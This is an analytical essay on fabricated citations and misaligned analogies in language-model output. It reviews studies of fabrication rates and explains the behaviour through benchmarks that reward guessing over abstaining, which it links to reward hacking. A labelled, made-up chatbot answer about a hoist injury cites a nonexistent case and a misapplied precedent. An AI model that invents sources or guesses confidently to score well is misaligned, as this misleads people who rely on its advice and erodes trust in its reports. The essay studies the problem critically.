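# Fabricated References and Misaligned Analogies in Language Model Writing, and Their Effects on Trust and Accountability

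## What citations and analogies do in expert writing

People now ask large language models for legal opinions, medical summaries and literature reviews. Such writing relies on citations, which point to works that back a statement, and on analogies, which support a claim about one case by comparing it to a similar one. A model can get either wrong and still write fluently. This problem is commonly called *hallucination*, meaning output that reads as fact but is false or has no basis in a source. The word covers everything from a wrong date to an imaginary court, so narrower terms are useful for errors that make a claim look supported when it isn't.

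Suppose a warehouse worker noticed that a hoist's cable was frayed, used the hoist anyway, and was hurt when the cable snapped. He asks a chatbot whether he can sue the manufacturer. The answer below is made up for illustration.

> You have a strong claim. In *Pellow v. Tarrant Hoists Ltd.* (1961) the court awarded damages to a warehouseman on nearly identical facts. You had noticed the fraying, but a manufacturer is liable even for defects the injured person knew about (*Haseldine v. CA Daw & Son Ltd.*, 1941). You are in the same position as the customer in *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. A manufacturer sold a defective product and someone came to harm, so the manufacturer must pay.

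*Pellow v. Tarrant Hoists* does not exist. It is a *fabricated reference*, meaning a reference whose title matches no existing work, and it leads the worker to think that a court has already decided a case like his. (Had the answer cited a real case under the wrong year, that would be an *altered reference*: a reference to a real work with some details wrong.)

*Haseldine* is a real case which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), allowed recovery against an engineering firm whose negligent repairs made a lift collapse. That ruling does not establish that people can recover for defects they knew about. The answer contains an *unsupported citation*, a citation of a real source that does not establish the claim it is attached to, and it leads the worker to believe that knowing about the defect does not hurt his case.

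The ginger beer case is real too, and the answer describes it correctly. But the House of Lords made the manufacturer's duty depend on the consumer having no chance to examine the product first, and the worker had looked at the cable. A *misaligned analogy* compares two cases that differ in a respect on which the conclusion depends, in this case the chance to inspect. The encyclopedia also describes *Farr v. Butters Brothers & Co.* (1932), in which a defective crane injured a workman who had been able to examine it and knew of its faults. The *Donoghue* principle did not apply to him. A careful lawyer would have started from *Farr*, which supports the opposite conclusion.

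### Pointing, crediting, checking

In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), the sociologist Robert K. Merton argued that much of science depends on footnotes. References serve what he called instrumental functions by directing readers to a writer's source, where they can judge its claims for themselves, find material the writer left out, and follow the source's own references to earlier work.

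Merton called the other functions symbolic, and the main one is credit. On his account, scientists establish ownership of a finding by publishing it for others to use, and those who use it acknowledge the source. Each reference is "a pellet of peer recognition", and since almost every other reward in science follows from recognition, the habit of citing keeps people publishing. Merton thought a reference gives credit even when the citing author rejects the claim.

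Merton admitted that writers sometimes add references for show. Blechinger (2026), in *Probabilistic Obliteration and Formulaic Fabrication*, applied his scheme to references that chatbots invent. These have no instrumental function, because they lead to nothing a reader could consult. Their symbolic function is less clear. When an invented title carries a real scholar's name, the scholar gets a sort of credit, though for no actual work, and the name may be there only because it is common in the model's training text. Their remaining function is ornamental. Blechinger, a librarian, also argues that citation in universities has become a formula emptied of meaning, and that this is why machines can imitate it so well. That conclusion seems too strong, because an invented reference misleads only readers who still expect references to lead to real sources.

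### Carrying a conclusion across

An analogy supports a claim by comparison. According to the Stanford encyclopedia, it argues that because two things are alike in certain known respects, a further feature of the first, or one like it, also belongs to the second. The *source* is the familiar case we reason from, and the *target* is the case we reason about. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) gives the example of a teacher explaining that an electric circuit is like a plumbing system. The plumbing is the source and the circuit is the target. In the hoist answer, the ginger beer is the source.

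Analogies vary widely in how much support they give a claim. Engineers have predicted stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the equations for ideal fluid flow match those for twisting. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" that they too have living creatures. Both arguments start from true similarities, but the engineers knew that the similarity they relied on governed the quantity they wanted to predict, and Reid had no such knowledge about moons and life. *Analogy*, a review of the psychology (Gentner, 2025), notes that analogical inferences are not guaranteed to be correct and that people must evaluate them after drawing them.

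Lawyers face the same problem with higher stakes. Harvard University's *How Reasoning By Analogy Works in Law* explains that a legal comparison persuades only if readers sense that the extra trait is likely to accompany the shared ones, or that treating the two cases alike would be wise. The words "defective product" and "came to harm" in the hoist answer encourage that impression, and the answer omits the fact that would dispel it.

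### The step from support to claim

Citations and analogies look like different devices, but both offer something as support and then ask the reader to take a step. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), gave that step a name. He began with what a person takes on by asserting anything: if someone challenges the assertion, the speaker must be able to make it good. Philosophers speak here of *epistemic responsibility*, the duty to have adequate grounds for what one asserts and to be able to produce them. (*Accountability* is a social matter. It is an arrangement under which an identifiable party must explain an error, correct it and bear the consequences. If the worker loses in court, it is far from obvious who that party would be.)

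Someone challenging a claim can ask two different questions. "What have you got to go on?" calls for facts, which Toulmin called data. In his stock example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, and the datum is that Harry was born in Bermuda. The challenger may accept this and still ask, "How do you get there?" The speaker then needs a rule rather than more facts, in this case that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. Toulmin called this rule a warrant. A *warrant* is what entitles a writer to move from the support to the claim.

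Warrants are general, so they need a different kind of proof from facts about Harry. Toulmin called that proof backing, and here it comes from the nationality statutes. In their *Introduction* to a collection on Toulmin's model, Hitchcock and Verheij (2006) stress that acceptable backing differs from field to field. It may be a statute, a census or a system of classification. Most warrants also have exceptions. Harry's birthplace proves little if both his parents were foreigners. Toulmin also noticed that people state their data openly but leave their warrants unspoken, so readers can easily miss a bad step.

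A citation fits the pattern as an argument from authority. ICAR's *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)*, an encyclopedia entry from a French research laboratory, reproduces an example from 1960. The datum is that Klaus Knorr, a Princeton professor, says that Soviet leaders hold a certain view about nuclear forces in Europe. The claim is that they do hold it. The warrant is that Knorr is reliable on the subject, which his post, impartiality and record support. The argument weakens if better-qualified authorities disagree.

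The three faults in the hoist answer are in different parts of its argument. *Pellow* supplies no datum, because no court ever decided a case by that name. *Haseldine* supplies a datum, a ruling on negligent repairs, but no accepted rule connects it to a claim about defects the victim knew of. The ginger beer comparison has accurate data on both sides, but it needs a warrant such as "whoever makes a defective product must pay anyone it injures", which is broader than the rule the courts had established.

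The warrant behind a comparison can be hard to identify. In *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002), Hitchcock considers the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. Many rules would justify that step. One covers only things no more dangerous than alcohol, another covers anything no more dangerous than something legal, and a third extends from legality to any social status. The argument doesn't show which rule the speaker had in mind, so Hitchcock proposes asking instead whether any of the candidates is an established rule.

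Some argumentation theorists have objected that in practice nobody can tell data and warrants apart. Hitchcock tried to separate them in 50 arguments drawn at random from books in a university library and had trouble with one. This shows that the distinction is workable, but because he did the sorting himself, it is weaker evidence that two readers would sort an argument the same way.

### How a model produces them

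Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) traces hallucination to this procedure. After "In *Pellow v.*", for example, a surname or a company name is likely. A company name is likely to be followed by "Ltd." and then a year in brackets. Each step adds something that belongs in a case citation without checking a law report.

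Digital Humanities Now summarizes an analysis of "Education Governance and Datafication", a non-existent work that keeps reappearing under the names of two real scholars, Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva. Invented references like this one recombine real authors, journals, dates and keywords.

Where the training text is plentiful and consistent, a language model's likely continuation also tends to be true. Shao mentions a 2025 study by Volk and colleagues in which ChatGPT hallucinated only 0.6 percent of its academic references on scientific topics with a broad consensus. Blechinger's conclusion that a model's output has nothing to do with correct and incorrect, only with linguistic probability, is therefore a fair description of the mechanism but a poor predictor of how accurate the output will be.

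All this describes a model answering from what it learned in training. With *retrieval*, software searches for documents before or while the model answers and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. Because those passages contain real titles and findings, the model invents references less often, though it still invents some.

Systems that retrieve documents make other errors too. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which summarizes search results, found an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers and cited it as fact. According to Blechinger, a system may also misread the document it cites, or answer when none of the retrieved documents contains the answer. The right response in that last case is *abstention*, which means declining to answer or to supply a reference.

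### What a reader can look up

Anyone with access to the right catalogue can check whether a cited work exists. *How Common Are Hallucinated Citations In Academic Papers?* (2026), a post on the blog Dispatches from Turtle Island, includes the abstract of an audit of 111 million references, which calls citations "a uniquely verifiable object" for this reason. Because references can be checked, fabricated ones can be counted. The *fabrication rate* is either the share of references that are fabricated or the share of responses that contain a fabricated reference, and it means little unless the reader knows which. If a model gives ten references per response and invents one each time, its rate is 10 percent of references and 100 percent of responses.

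Software can look up the references. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a design in which the model writes only a document's identification code instead of a full citation. An ordinary program checks that the code matches a retrieved document, then inserts the stored reference. This prevents the model from inventing a title, but the model can still attach a real code to a sentence that the document does not support. Catching that error requires reading the document.

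Readers also need access to a source to check a citation. Lawyers cite some American court decisions by their numbers in Westlaw, a subscription database. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* (2026) argues for a way for everyone to verify these citations. Federal appeals courts already require lawyers who cite unpublished cases to file copies.

No catalogue of sound analogies exists, and probably no one could compile one. Bartha (2020), a philosopher who studies analogy, accepts that analogical reasoning has no universal formal schema. Judges argue from analogy openly and often, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* reports no consensus on why similarity between two situations is a reason to treat them alike. Anyone checking an analogy has to know both cases and work out which features matter.

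Most people who ask for expert advice cannot do that, so they rely on trust. *Calibrated trust* rises and falls with the reliability of its source, and a clean list of references is weak evidence that the comparisons hold. If the worker looked up every case in the answer, he would strike out *Pellow* within minutes, and *Haseldine* once he had read it. *Donoghue* would pass this check, but he would still have to notice for himself that the case depended on whether the customer could have inspected the bottle.

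## References that do not exist

*Pellow v. Tarrant Hoists*, cited in the hoist answer, is clearly invented. Many faulty references are harder to classify. Some name a real paper but list the wrong authors, and others give an identifier that leads to a different paper. Researchers who count invented references have to decide which of these to include, and published rates vary partly because they make different choices.

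### Fabricated or altered

A reference is fabricated if its title is invented, even when the authors and the journal are real. If the title is real but any or all of its other details are wrong, the reference is altered.

A reference can combine a real title with another paper's identifier. PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, gives each paper a number, and most journal articles also have a DOI, a permanent code that links to the publisher's page. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gave the exact title of a published study of cardiovascular fat tissue, but with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. A reader who follows the number will suspect that the study was invented, but a search for the title finds it, so the reference is altered. A reference with an invented title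 and a working identifier is fabricated, and anyone who only checks that the link opens will miss the fabrication.

Invented coauthors don't make a reference fabricated either, because readers can still find the source. A model might give the right title, journal, year and first author, then add four people who had nothing to do with the paper. Some of the credit that Merton described would then go to the wrong people.

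A reference attributed to Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, is a less clear case. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a feature in *Nature* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), reports that Cabanac learned from a Google Scholar notification early in 2026 that an article in a dental journal had cited him, but he didn't recognize the cited work. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. The reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and the DOI did not lead to the preprint.

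"Altered" seems a better label for this reference than "fabricated", because there was an identifiable original. One of the dental article's authors called it "a corrupted citation", and in March the journal corrected it to cite the preprint. Read strictly, the rule would make it a fabrication, since no work has quite that title. A title can evidently differ a little from the real one and still count as a match, though how much is a matter of judgment.

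A reference can have real parts and still be fabricated. Naddaf and Quill examine a reference that a model produced in a 2025 study. The reference cites a nonexistent 2022 article by Schleider, Abel and Weisz on single-session mental health treatment. Schleider has published on the subject, and Abel and Weisz have published with Schleider. The volume number is plausible for the year, and the DOI begins the way the cited journal's DOIs do.

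The difference between a fabricated reference and a real one with an error matters to people who act on what they read. A doctor should give a real trial the same weight even if the reference misspells an author's name, but should give no weight to a trial that doesn't exist. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested references for neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain and nerve injuries. It found that 27 percent of the references from GPT and 50 percent of those from Grok were fabricated, including references to clinical trials that nobody ran.

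Software that checks references by matching titles can mistake real works for fabrications. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), researchers had six models fill in missing citations and looked up the titles in a large database. They then took 100 unmatched titles from each of two models and had another model search the web for them. Of GPT-5.1's unmatched titles, 21 percent were correct titles that the database search had missed, 51 percent were inaccurate titles of real works, and 28 percent were fabrications. For the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shares were 3, 24 and 73 percent. Counting every unmatched title as a fabrication would therefore have more than tripled GPT-5.1's total and raised Haiku's by about a third. If other capable models resemble GPT-5.1 here, title matching will overstate their fabrications the most.

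### Twenty-six models answering from memory

Topaz and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of biomedical references. They took 69 passages from published papers in ten fields and replaced one reference in each with a placeholder. Then they asked 26 models from eight developers for the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year and PubMed number or DOI. The models were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and none could search the web. The team used two wordings of the prompt and repeated runs, and collected 24,518 responses that it could classify.

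A program looked for each title in PubMed, Google Scholar and two other indexes, Crossref and OpenAlex. It ignored capitals and punctuation and gave each candidate a similarity score of 2M/T, where M is the number of characters in the stretches that two titles share and T is the total number of characters in both. Identical titles score 1. When a pair scored 0.90 or more, a person checked that the two titles really belonged to the same paper. Each response then went into one of four classes:

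- *Verifiable* (30.9 percent): the title matches a real paper, and at least one identifier leads to that paper.
- *Partial match* (12.0 percent): the title matches a real paper, but no identifier leads to it.
- *Fabricated* (55.4 percent): the title matches no paper in the indexes.
- *Declined* (1.7 percent): the model refused to supply a reference.

A verifiable reference can still have mistakes, so the team also compared the journal, year and authors with the paper's record. The author list passed only if the surnames and first initials matched the true ones in order, starting with the first author. The list could stop early with "et al.", but it failed if it included invented coauthors, even when the first author was correct.

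Only 14.9 percent of all responses were correct in every field. After subtracting these, the fabrications and the refusals, about 28 percent remain, nearly all of them altered references. Among verifiable references, 97.1 percent had the right journal and 95.8 percent the right year, but only 51.7 percent of those that named individual authors had the right author list. In the incorrect lists, the model typically got the first author right and made up the others.

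Models that cited real papers equally often did not always describe them equally well. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from Anthropic, produced verifiable references at almost the same rate, 77.6 and 76.6 percent, but Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7 percent of those references and Sonnet in only 28.7 percent. Opus 4.6 had the best overall record of the 26 models, yet only 54.6 percent of its responses were correct in every field.

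Fabrication rates ranged from 10.2 percent of responses for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4 percent for Ministral 3B, a small model that produced no verifiable references. When a developer supplied models of different sizes, the smallest always produced the fewest verifiable references.

The five models released in 2026 had a combined fabrication rate of 35.3 percent, and 31.8 percent of their responses were correct in every field. These averages don't represent any of the five well. The fabrication rate was 71.4 percent for Mistral Small, 40.2 percent for Grok 4.3, and below 20 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Mistral Small produced about a quarter of the group's responses but about half of the fabrications.

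The test may have been a hard one. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the team removed was itself a fabrication that had got into print. Some of those passages may make claims that no real paper supports, which would leave a model without a good answer. The team wanted to know whether the same text would prompt an invention again. It often did, but the models invented different references, whose titles had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the old ones. Topaz and colleagues found little change when they reweighted their results to restore the planned mix of 50 such passages and 19 ordinary ones, but this doesn't show how the models would do on ordinary passages alone.

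The matching rule also raises the measured fabrication rate somewhat. The team acknowledges that a real work cited under a heavily reworded title would score below 0.90 and count as fabricated. But the test was lenient about what counted as verifiable, because a reference only had to name a real paper and nobody checked whether that paper supported the passage.

### Counting refusals

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, largely because it often declined to give a reference. It declined in 199 of its 382 responses and fabricated a reference in 39. Those 39 are 10.2 percent of all its responses, but 21.3 percent of the 183 in which it supplied a reference.

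Among the other models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 declined often enough for the choice of denominator to matter much. The last column below is calculated from Topaz and colleagues' figures for each model.

| Model | Declined | Fabricated, share of all responses | Fabricated, share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.1% | 10.2% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.6% | 13.0% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
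| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3% | 18.5% | 18.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.9% | 32.7% | 38.4% |

The share of all responses measures how often a request ends in an invented reference, and Opus 4.8 has the lowest rate. For someone who already has a reference from the model, the relevant rate is the share of answers, which is higher for Opus 4.8 than for Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6.

Opus 4.8 deserves credit for declining half its prompts, but it still fabricated a slightly larger share of its answers than Opus 4.6, which declined almost none. The gap itself means little, because the number and mix of responses differed between the models. However, if Opus 4.8 had declined the prompts on which it would have invented something, its remaining answers should have been unusually reliable, and there is no sign that they were.

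When a response contains several references, the error rate also depends on whether one counts references or whole responses. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* describes 350 queries about orthopaedic guidelines, which produced 2,736 references, or about eight per response. Of these references, 7.1 percent were fabricated and 49.3 percent were correct in every detail, but only 8 percent of the responses had a reference list with no errors. Altered references were much more common than fabricated ones, as 37.3 percent had the wrong PubMed number and 30.7 percent had a mistake in the title.

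### Other tasks, other rates

According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), Walters and Wilder tested ChatGPT in 2023 and found that 55 percent of the references from GPT-3.5 were fabricated, against 18 percent from GPT-4. Combining these rates with those of newer models to show a trend would be misleading, because the tests asked for different things. Naddaf and Quill report that GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, fabricated nearly 20 percent of 176 references when Linardon and colleagues had it write six reviews on mental health in 2025. In Topaz and colleagues' test, the same model fabricated 35.9 percent of the time.

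*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on computer science references. The researchers gave each model a field and an example paper and asked for 10, 20 or 30 related references. The prompt required exactly that number and ruled out explanations, apologies and empty lists, so the models had no permitted way to decline. The researchers could read 331,809 of the returned references. They counted a reference as invalid if they found no title at least 90 percent similar to the one given, and they ignored errors in the rest of the reference. Half of the references were invalid, with rates ranging from 14.23 percent for DeepSeek's model to 94.93 percent for Tencent's Hunyuan.

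In Topaz and colleagues' test, that DeepSeek model, V3.1, fabricated 43.9 percent of the time. One likely reason for the difference is that Xu and colleagues let models choose any paper related to the topic. A model could therefore cite famous works, and the correct references that came up most often were well known, such as the computer vision paper that introduced the U-Net image model. Filling a gap in a passage requires a particular paper, often an obscure one. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did about equally badly in both tests (45.84 and 48.1 percent).

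Rates also varied by subject and date, which a single average does not show. Across the 13 models, 28.8 percent of references in computational linguistics were invalid, compared with 80.2 percent in digital libraries. The rate was 27.6 percent for references dated 2000 and 98.8 percent for those dated 2025. Someone who asks for classic papers in a popular field is far less likely to get invalid references than someone who asks for last year's work in a small one.

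How firmly the user demands references may also matter. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, two versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents under different instructions. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written under looser instructions more often made unsupported claims. If this finding holds, telling a model to cite everything changes the type of error but does not necessarily reduce the number of errors. However, the sample is small, and the study counts fabricated and altered references together.

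Asking for more references may have a similar effect. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a study of searches in cardiology, found that ChatGPT-5 fabricated no references in lists of up to ten. In longer lists, ten references (17 percent) were fabricated, all after the eleventh place. Nine of them were on one emerging topic, for which the researchers had requested 22 articles. Xu and colleagues, however, found no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30 references, so length alone is probably not the cause. The model may fabricate references when asked for more papers on a new topic than it can correctly cite.

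### Newer models and models that search

The newest models do far better on at least one task. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 33 models 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions and checked the statute sections the models cited. Working from memory, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none of them. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one in 4,940, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon one in 3,692.

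Those rates are tiny, but legal codes number their sections in sequence, so a wrong guess will often match some other real section, whereas a wrong guess at a paper's title won't match any paper. Even for the best commercial models, only 39 to 61 percent of the sections cited were among those the court had relied on.

The latest results on scholarly references are for slightly older models. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) reports that every reference from ChatGPT Pro 5.5 had the correct title, authors, year and journal. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one physics project.

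Retrieval seems to make the larger difference. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarizes a study by Shin and colleagues, who had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 cardiology reviews with web search on. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed and found errors in 11.5 percent of GPT-5.5's, 29.2 percent of Claude's and 29.6 percent of Gemini's. Only 0.6 percent of these errors were pure fabrications, or fewer than two per thousand references. In Topaz and colleagues' test, without search, Opus 4.8 fabricated 21.3 percent of its answers and GPT-5.5 fabricated 14.5 percent. The tasks differ, but hardly enough to explain such a wide gap.

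In 77 percent of the errors, the PubMed number was valid but led to a different article. A wrong number alone doesn't show that a real paper was cited for a claim it doesn't contain, which is how Yesil Science describes these errors. On these figures, search has nearly eliminated invented papers but left many wrong details.

However, when Xu and colleagues turned on online search together with step-by-step reasoning, the average rate of invalid references rose from 52.65 to 54.78 percent, and GPT-5's rose from 42.54 to 58.97 percent. This is weak evidence against retrieval. The team accessed the models through an outside service, and its search setting may not have activated the tools that the companies' own products use. The comparison also does not separate the effect of search from that of the reasoning prompt.

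### Ordinary use

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,264 real conversations that 613 people had donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When the chatbots searched the web, they invented 1 to 2 percent of the links they cited. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found a higher rate, 3 to 13 percent, in a test of ten models from 2024 and 2025. But a link is easier to get right than a full reference, because the model can copy it whole from the search results.

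Chatbots also answer most messages without searching the web. About 6 percent of exchanges in the donated ChatGPT conversations involved a search, though the share has been rising. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models, GPT-5.3 searched on 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Users who don't notice whether the model searched can't tell which error rates apply to its answer.

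Tests with prepared prompts can't give the rate of fabricated references in ordinary use. Xu and colleagues call their figures a controlled baseline for that reason, and Topaz and colleagues warn that rates may differ when people don't explicitly ask for every bibliographic detail. The ordinary rate could be higher or lower. A student who asks for thirty references at once may get a larger share of fabricated ones than the tests found, while someone writing about a well-known subject may rarely get any.

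The number of invented references that reach readers also depends on how often people ask for references and how many of the bad ones they catch, neither of which prompted tests measure. The dental article that miscited Cabanac shows that a bad reference can get through even when authors report checking. Its coauthor Brett Duane told Naddaf and Quill that the team had used ChatGPT to help find references and had independently verified them all. He said the corrupted one was added accidentally during drafting.

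## Why language models invent references

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", a plausible title for a computer scientist who works on learning theory. DeepSeek and Llama gave different titles and placed the degree at Harvard and MIT. Kalai actually wrote his dissertation, *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*, at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

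Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. In *pretraining*, a developer fits a model to a huge amount of text. The resulting *base model* lacks many facts but can still write plausible sentences about them. In *post-training*, the developer turns the base model into an assistant, and the usual ways of grading it reward an answer even when the model has little basis for it.

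### Writing and judging

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models can invent facts even without mistakes in the training text or the limits of writing one token at a time. People often blame the second because a model can begin a sentence that has no accurate ending. The proof assumes error-free training text and covers any model trained to match the distribution of that text. A model can avoid errors entirely by always answering "I don't know" or by only reciting its training documents, but either would be a poor model of how people write.

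The proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. In this task, half the statements come from the training text and half are picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. A language model can sort them because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are E plausible falsehoods, the rule is to accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E and reject it otherwise.

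A model that sorts badly must also write badly. If it accepts a falsehood, it gives that falsehood a probability above 1/E and will write it at least that often. If it rejects many true statements, it gives them very little probability, and the remainder has to go somewhere, since probabilities add up to one. Most of it goes to falsehoods. Adding up both kinds of mistake gives a lower bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the pile sorted wrongly) − V/E − δ

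V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of wrong ones. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about half a percent. If a model sorts 20 percent of a set of birthdays wrongly and δ is close to zero, at least 39 percent of the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the share of the training text that the model would accept and the share of its own output that it would accept. When δ is large, the bound is weak, because the probability missing from the rejected truths may have gone to other truths. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small because, whenever the two shares differ, scaling the accepted statements' probabilities up or down would improve the fit to the training text, and training tends to make such simple improvements.

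### Facts that appear once

Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has seen enough text rarely misspells a word. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't infer one from a thousand others and has to have seen each one.

Alan Turing estimated how much a sample has missed by counting the items that appear in it exactly once. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about 20 percent of further birthday facts will be new to the model. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a base model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Their theorem subtracts some corrections from this figure, the largest of which falls from about 12 percentage points for a million training examples to half a point for a billion. They also show that a calibrated model can reduce its error rate to roughly the share of facts seen once, so the bound is close to the best such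 a model can do.

Suppose only two later papers cite an article on the fatigue of hoist cables. The subject makes some words in the title likely, but it doesn't determine the title, and a great many wrong titles are plausible. If the reference appears in the training text once or not at all, the base model learns what titles about hoist cables look like but doesn't learn this one. When the article should be cited, the model spreads its probability over many titles, nearly all of which belong to no paper, and the software picks one. To the reader, that title looks the same as one the model has memorized.

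The estimate is an average over questions that occur in the same proportions as in the training text, so it doesn't imply that the model will be wrong about every fact it saw only once.

Kalai and Santosh Vempala published an earlier version of the theorem in 2024, but it fits references less well. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier version defined facts by what the training source contains, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia. By that standard, even a correct reference would be a hallucination if it cited a paper not mentioned there. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors directly.

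### What GPT-4.1 remembered

If this account is right, models should recall often-cited papers better than obscure ones. Niimi (2025) tested this in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, using GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has since superseded. Niimi asked the model for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, then looked up all 100 references on Google Scholar. Outsiders can't count how often a paper appears in the training text, so Niimi used each paper's citation count instead.

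Fifteen references were completely correct, 68 named real papers but had some details wrong, and 17 were fabricated. Among the real papers, those with more citations had more accurate references. The similarity of the model's reference to the true one correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of the paper's citation count, so accuracy rose about as much from 10 to 100 citations as from 100 to 1,000.

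Niimi also reports that recall starts to take over from invention at about 90 citations, and that above 1,248 the model reproduces references almost word for word. The second threshold is doubtful because it is just the citation count of the least-cited paper in a cluster of near-perfect references, and Niimi's own examples of errors include papers with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. The last of these is a famous paper on generative adversarial networks, for which the model gave the right authors but a title that resembles a survey of the subject. It probably made this error because several well-known papers have very similar titles.

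The study supports the general account, but it doesn't test the bound. GPT-4.1 is not a base model, and it chose the papers itself, so the sample leans toward well-known work. The prompt also required five papers and no explanation. The model could leave a field blank if unsure, but it had no real opportunity to decline.

### Format and content

GPT-4.1 also gave Niimi an invented 2010 article on customer analysis. Like other invented references, it mixed real and made-up parts, but each part was where it belongs in a citation.

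The format of a reference is easier to learn than its contents because every reference repeats the format. Authors come before the title, and the volume comes before the page numbers, whatever the paper is about. A model trained on a million references has had a million examples of the format, but perhaps only one of a particular title. It can learn a short rule from a modest number of examples and apply it to new cases, but nobody can work out an arbitrary fact from other facts like it.

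The same reasoning applies to the parts of a single reference. In Niimi's partly wrong references, titles and first authors were more accurate when the paper had even a moderate number of citations, while coauthors and journal names were almost always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000. Web pages and lecture notes often mention a paper's title and first author, but full author lists rarely appear outside reference lists. This may explain why the models in Topaz and colleagues' test so often got the first author right and invented the others.

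Niimi's finding about dates is less convincing. The accuracy of the year was almost unrelated to citation count, and Niimi suggests that the model estimates the year from when research on the topic was most active. The prompt may be a simpler explanation. Niimi asked for recent papers and included a sample record dated 2023, and GPT-4.1 gave 2023 as the year in all four error cases that Niimi prints. In Topaz and colleagues' test, by contrast, verifiable references nearly always had the right year.

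### When a guess costs nothing

A model that can't produce the right title could still abstain. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students in an exam to explain why they often guess instead. Suppose a model has partly memorized a paper, and its best guess has a 10 percent chance of being right. On a test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, guessing scores 0.1 on average and abstaining scores 0. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, guessing scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 on average, so abstaining is better.

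If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a guess is worthwhile only when its chance of being right is above t. The break-even chance is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 point, 75 percent for 3 points, and 90 percent for 9 points. (The paper gives 2 points as the penalty for 75 percent, but its formula gives 3.) With no penalty, a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right.

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but an abstention may score below an answer rated fair that contains invented facts. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same problem in four benchmarks that have long dominated published rankings. On such tests, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure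 will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues propose that mainstream benchmarks state the penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions, as some national exams have done. They argue that special hallucination tests won't be enough while the main rankings still reward guessing. *I-CALM* (2026) applies a similar idea outside testing, by stating the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the prompt without retraining the model. Blaming the benchmarks understates developers' responsibility, though, since they decide what to train their models for.

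### How often current models guess

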